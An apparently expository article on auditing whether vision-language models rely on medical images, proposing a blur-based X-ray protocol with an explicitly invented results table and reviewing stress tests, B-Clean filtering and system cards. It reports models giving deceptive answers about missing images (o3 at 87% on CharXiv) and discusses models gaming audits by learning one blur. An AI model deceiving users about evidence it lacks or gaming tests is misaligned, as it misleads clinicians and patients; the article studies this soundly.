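A standard hearing test finds the faintest tone a person can hear at each of several pitches. International standards specify how to calibrate the earphones and how quiet the room has to be. They also set the zero of the scale at each pitch to the typical threshold of young adults with normal hearing. In the usual procedure, the tester lowers the tone by 10 decibels after each response and raises it by 5 after each miss. The threshold is the lowest level at which the person responds to at least half of the tones presented on the way up. A person who responds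 readily can get a somewhat lower threshold, because this procedure doesn't separate sensitivity from the criterion. But results are comparable between clinics, because they use the same tones, steps and zero.

In an automated visual-field test, a person looks at a fixed point and presses a button when they see a spot of light elsewhere. The widely used Humphrey analyser shows each spot for a fifth of a second and keeps the spots' size, their positions and the background brightness standard. Its report compares the person's thresholds with those of healthy people of the same age and estimates the rate of false positives, which are presses that no light could have caused. Zero on the decibel scale is the machine's maximum brightness, which can differ between manufacturers, so raw values from different manufacturers' machines are not interchangeable.

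An audit of a model can copy most of this, but it has no obvious equivalent of a comparison group of healthy people of the same age. A group of radiologists reading the same blurred images would come close.

Comparisons also require knowing roughly how often each observer fails on easy trials, which is called the lapse rate. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, warn against comparing staircase thresholds between people whose lapse rates may differ. In one of their earlier studies, children got 19% of the easy trials wrong, while the rate for trained adults rarely approaches 5%. Models differ at least as much in their performance on sharp images, so an audit has to report that performance too.

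### A protocol for one model and one channel

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a vision-language model uses the X-ray when it answers questions about wrist fractures. The audit could have six steps.

1. Name the channel and the claim. The channel is the X-ray. The claim is that the model's answers depend on it at any blur the hospital is likely to encounter, here up to 8 pixels.
2. Collect 700 pairs of X-rays, each with one fractured wrist and one intact wrist. Each pair has its own question with a short patient history, which is the same for both images.
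3. Write down the scale, controls, prompts, tolerance and threshold rule before sending any queries. The scale is Gaussian blur in pixels at the model's input size, and it ends with a blank image. The tolerance is a 5-point difference in yes rates.
4. Run a pilot on 100 pairs. Start with a few widely spaced blur widths, then add widths where the dependence drops. Leave these pairs out of the main test.
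5. Test the other 600 pairs at a fixed set of levels. Do this once with a forced yes or no, once with abstention allowed, and once with the reversed question, "Is the bone intact?"
6. Fit the curve, run equivalence tests from the blurriest level towards the sharpest, and publish every level's results.

The pilot also shows whether 600 pairs are enough. If the model gives different answers to the two images in 15% of pairs at heavy blur, and the true dependence is zero, the test has an 87% chance of showing that dependence is within 5 points of zero. If the answers differ in 30% of pairs, the tester needs about 1,030 pairs for an 80% chance. The tester can use the pilot to choose the levels and the number of pairs, but not to change the tolerance.

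Fixing the conditions in writing has a precedent in medical AI. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that each task have a predefined list of the situations that matter most. Their example list for an assistant that writes MRI reports includes scans from the top four scanner vendors, different resolutions and common imaging artefacts. In this example, the assistant may refuse if the image quality is too low.

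### The query budget

The main test has seven levels: sharp, five blur widths and blank.

| Part of the audit | Items | Conditions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 pairs | 6 blur widths | 1,200 |
| Forced yes or no | 600 pairs | 7 levels | 8,400 |
| Abstention allowed | 600 pairs | 7 levels | 8,400 |
| Reversed question | 600 pairs | 7 levels | 8,400 |
| No image | 600 questions | 3 prompts, 2 calls each | 3,600 |
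| X-ray of another body part | 600 questions | 1 prompt | 600 |
| Same image sent again | 200 pairs | 3 levels | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 31,800 |

At one cent per query, this would cost $318. Collecting and checking 700 good pairs would probably cost much more.

Witton and colleagues suggest that measuring an accurate psychometric function in people takes perhaps more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. The audit uses 1,200 trials per level for each prompt, mainly because it has to show that a difference is close to zero. A tester who needs only the forced answers could drop the other two prompts and run 12,600 queries.

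### The results table

These invented results are for the forced yes-or-no prompt, except for the last column, which is for the run that allowed abstention. All intervals are 90%.

| Blur | Yes, fracture / no fracture | Difference in points | d′ | c | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 88% / 12% | 76 (73 to 79) | 2.35 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 2% |
| 4 pixels | 80% / 14% | 66 (62 to 70) | 1.92 ± 0.14 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 5% |
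| 8 pixels | 62% / 17% | 45 (41 to 49) | 1.26 ± 0.13 | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 12% |
| 16 pixels | 38% / 20% | 18 (15 to 21) | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 30% |
| 32 pixels | 26% / 22% | 4 (1 to 7) | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 46% |
| 64 pixels | 22% / 22% | 0 (−2 to 2) | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 61% |
| Blank | 22% / 22% | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0.00 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 97% |

The hospital's claim holds because the difference is still 45 points at 8 pixels. The blank and 64-pixel levels pass the 5-point equivalence test, but the 32-pixel level fails because its interval reaches 7 points. A logistic curve fitted to the differences gives a dependence threshold of about 30 pixels, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 36. The audit should report both the threshold and the equivalence test results, because only the threshold depends on the shape of the curve.

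The abstention column is probably the most useful for the hospital. At 32 pixels the model still answers 54% of the questions when it is free to abstain, although its forced answers hardly depend on the X-ray. It abstains reliably only when the image is blank.

The control results go below the table. For example, the model might say yes to 58% of the questions with no image and 22% with a blank one, which is a large presence effect. The report should also give the model version, date, prompts, temperature and reasoning setting.

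### What an ordinary API allows

Every figure in that table comes from text output, so an outside evaluator can run the whole audit on a commercial model. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could also plot ROC curves from graded answers and find a breaking level for each pair, with fewer repeated calls. Access to the model's internals could help a developer fix a problem the audit finds, by showing whether information about the fracture reaches the later layers without affecting the answer.

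An API can still make the conditions hard to match. Asadi and colleagues had to use a temperature of 1 because OpenAI's API didn't support zero for its reasoning models. They also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because high effort without an image sometimes led to endless loops. They found no significant difference in accuracy between high and medium effort on the datasets they checked, but an audit should still use one setting that works in every condition.

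The API may also behave differently from the product people use. In the companies' chat interfaces, the models noticed missing images more often than through the API. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this advantage. A hospital should therefore test the system it will use, including any text its software adds to the prompt.

### Stress tests in medicine

The closest thing to a published audit of this kind is a set of medical stress tests. Gu (2025) described them in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. Topol (2026), who took part in the work, mentioned Claude 3.5 when he announced its publication on June 26. That model does not appear in the preprint's results, so the published figures may differ from the preprint figures given here.

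One test used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that people had selected as requiring the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, so the selection didn't stop it from guessing many of the answers. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the better behaviour.

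Another test replaced the image with one that supported a different option. GPT-5 got 83.3% of the questions right with the original images and 51.7% with the replacements. This is nearly a paired test, but the preprint doesn't report how often GPT-5 got both versions of a question right. The two accuracies imply a share between 35% and 52%.

Gu recommends that developers report stress test results alongside accuracy and that pre-release audits be based on such tests. The tests remove or replace evidence but don't damage it by degrees, so they would give an audit its controls but not the curve showing how performance changes as damage increases.

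### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues' procedure, B-Clean, uses the candidate models to find the questions that don't need an image. It first gives every model the whole benchmark without images. It then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and tests all the models with images on the rest. The tester can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and remove the questions that it gets right.

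They applied the procedure, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

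Guessing surely inflated the original scores, but the changes in ranking on MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign of this, are weak evidence for it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both benchmarks, ending up 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA and 1.1 on MMMU-Pro. With this few questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks, before and after.

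GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing, but this doesn't mean that the images made it worse. The filter removes every question the model guessed correctly without images, so a model that ignored the images and always repeated its guesses would score zero on the rest. The usual guess rate therefore no longer applies, and a tester who wants a baseline has to run the remaining questions without images again.

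The most serious objection to B-Clean is that the filtered set depends on which models did the filtering. Removing only the questions that GPT-5.1 guessed would have left 586 MicroVQA questions instead of 240. A fourth model that guessed at random would remove about 48 more, and with enough models almost nothing would remain. A model that took no part in the filtering also has an advantage, because the questions it can guess are still in the set. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the procedure to comparisons among the models that took part.

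Paired items mostly avoid the problem, because guesses from the text add nothing to the difference in yes rates. Filtering is still useful for the many existing benchmarks without pairs, and a published list of removed questions would at least let different testers use the same set.

### Do regulators or laboratories ask for such tests?

Regulatory frameworks for medical AI commonly cover robustness but give little detail on how to test it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults but does not prescribe particular tests. It is unclear whether any regulator or standards body specifically requires developers to test a model with an input removed or degraded.

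A general robustness requirement would not fill this gap. A model is robust if its answers stay the same as its input gets worse, so a model that ignores its input would be perfectly robust.

Developers vary in whether and how they assess robustness. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was similar performance on several datasets, found for 33.3%. Only 5.9% had tests on shifted data, and 3.9% had tests on synthetic data.

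At least one laboratory has reported an input-removal test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test using CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI counted 9% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. Like other removal tests, this one doesn't show how models respond to blurred or partly unreadable charts.

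Later cards don't always build on this test. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only whether the model produces disallowed content in response to images. One of the model's main weaknesses listed in the card's health section is poorer context-seeking when information may be missing.

### Artificial damage and real faults

Flaws in real X-rays rarely resemble Gaussian blur. More often, the patient moves, the exposure is wrong, or someone photographs a screen with a phone. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, partly because test data often differ from routine records. Xian and colleagues similarly prefer realistic artefacts to arbitrary changes.

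An audit still needs artificial blur, because real faults don't come in even steps and seldom remove all of the evidence. But the tester can check the result against real faults, since many hospitals keep X-rays that staff rejected and repeated. The successful repeat shows what the rejected image should have contained. If the model depends on a few hundred of these rejected images far less than the blur curve suggests, the hospital shouldn't rely on the curve.

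*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks should help to find candidate models but not justify deploying them. The same limit applies even to a realistic audit, since a model can depend heavily on an X-ray and still misread it.

### Training on the test

If an audit always used the same blur, developers could train their models on it. This would be harmless if the model learned to read blurred images better, or to abstain when it couldn't read them. But it might instead learn to recognise that particular blur and remain as unreliable as before with a shaky photograph.

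OpenAI's missing-image result shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. The company trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do the task. The low rate on CharXiv may therefore reflect a real improvement that doesn't extend to every kind of question. Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates in every model they tested, including GPT-5, but they used different questions, settings and scoring.

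A paired test is harder to exploit than a removal test, because a model can raise its score only by answering the two images differently and in the right direction. It could still memorise public images, so the tester should keep the pairs private and replace them regularly. The tester should also keep at least one kind of damage secret and compare its curve with the published one. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) goes further in medical question answering, using AI agents to create new adversarial versions of the test questions.

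Developers can help by disclosing what they trained on. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.4 card that two tests of hidden malicious instructions use splits of its training data, so they don't show how the model handles new attacks. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training. An audit report should likewise identify which of its images and types of damage were used in training and which were created afterward.

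### When a high threshold is bad

A higher threshold is not always better. GPT-5 Mini, for example, relied too heavily on a picture. Abstaining is often the best response to a nearly useless image, and an audit that rewarded high thresholds could discourage it.

The hospital can use the separate run, in which the model is allowed to abstain, to set its own requirement, such as abstention on at least 90% of questions at every level beyond the dependence threshold. The model in the example would fail this requirement at 64 pixels, where it abstains on only 61% of questions.

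### One number for many tasks

A single threshold for "medical images" would hide large differences. In Gu's results, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.7 points on questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and by 13.3 points on those from *NEJM*. Replacing only the four wrong answer options on the 175 *NEJM* questions increased the images' contribution to accuracy from 29 to 71 points.

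The preprint's robustness score, which combines five tests, shows a problem with averaging different measures. One test lowers the score when a model loses accuracy without images, and another lowers it when a model does better than chance without them. On the first test, GPT-4o loses about 12 points and GPT-5 about 7, probably in part because GPT-4o refuses more often when it has no image. The score therefore penalises GPT-4o for refusing, which the second test is meant to encourage.

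An audit should report a separate curve and threshold for each task, and no average across tasks. This multiplies the work, since ten findings would take 318,000 queries and 7,000 pairs of images. A hospital that can't do that much would learn more from a full audit of the two or three findings where a wrong answer does the most harm than from a small sample for each of the ten.
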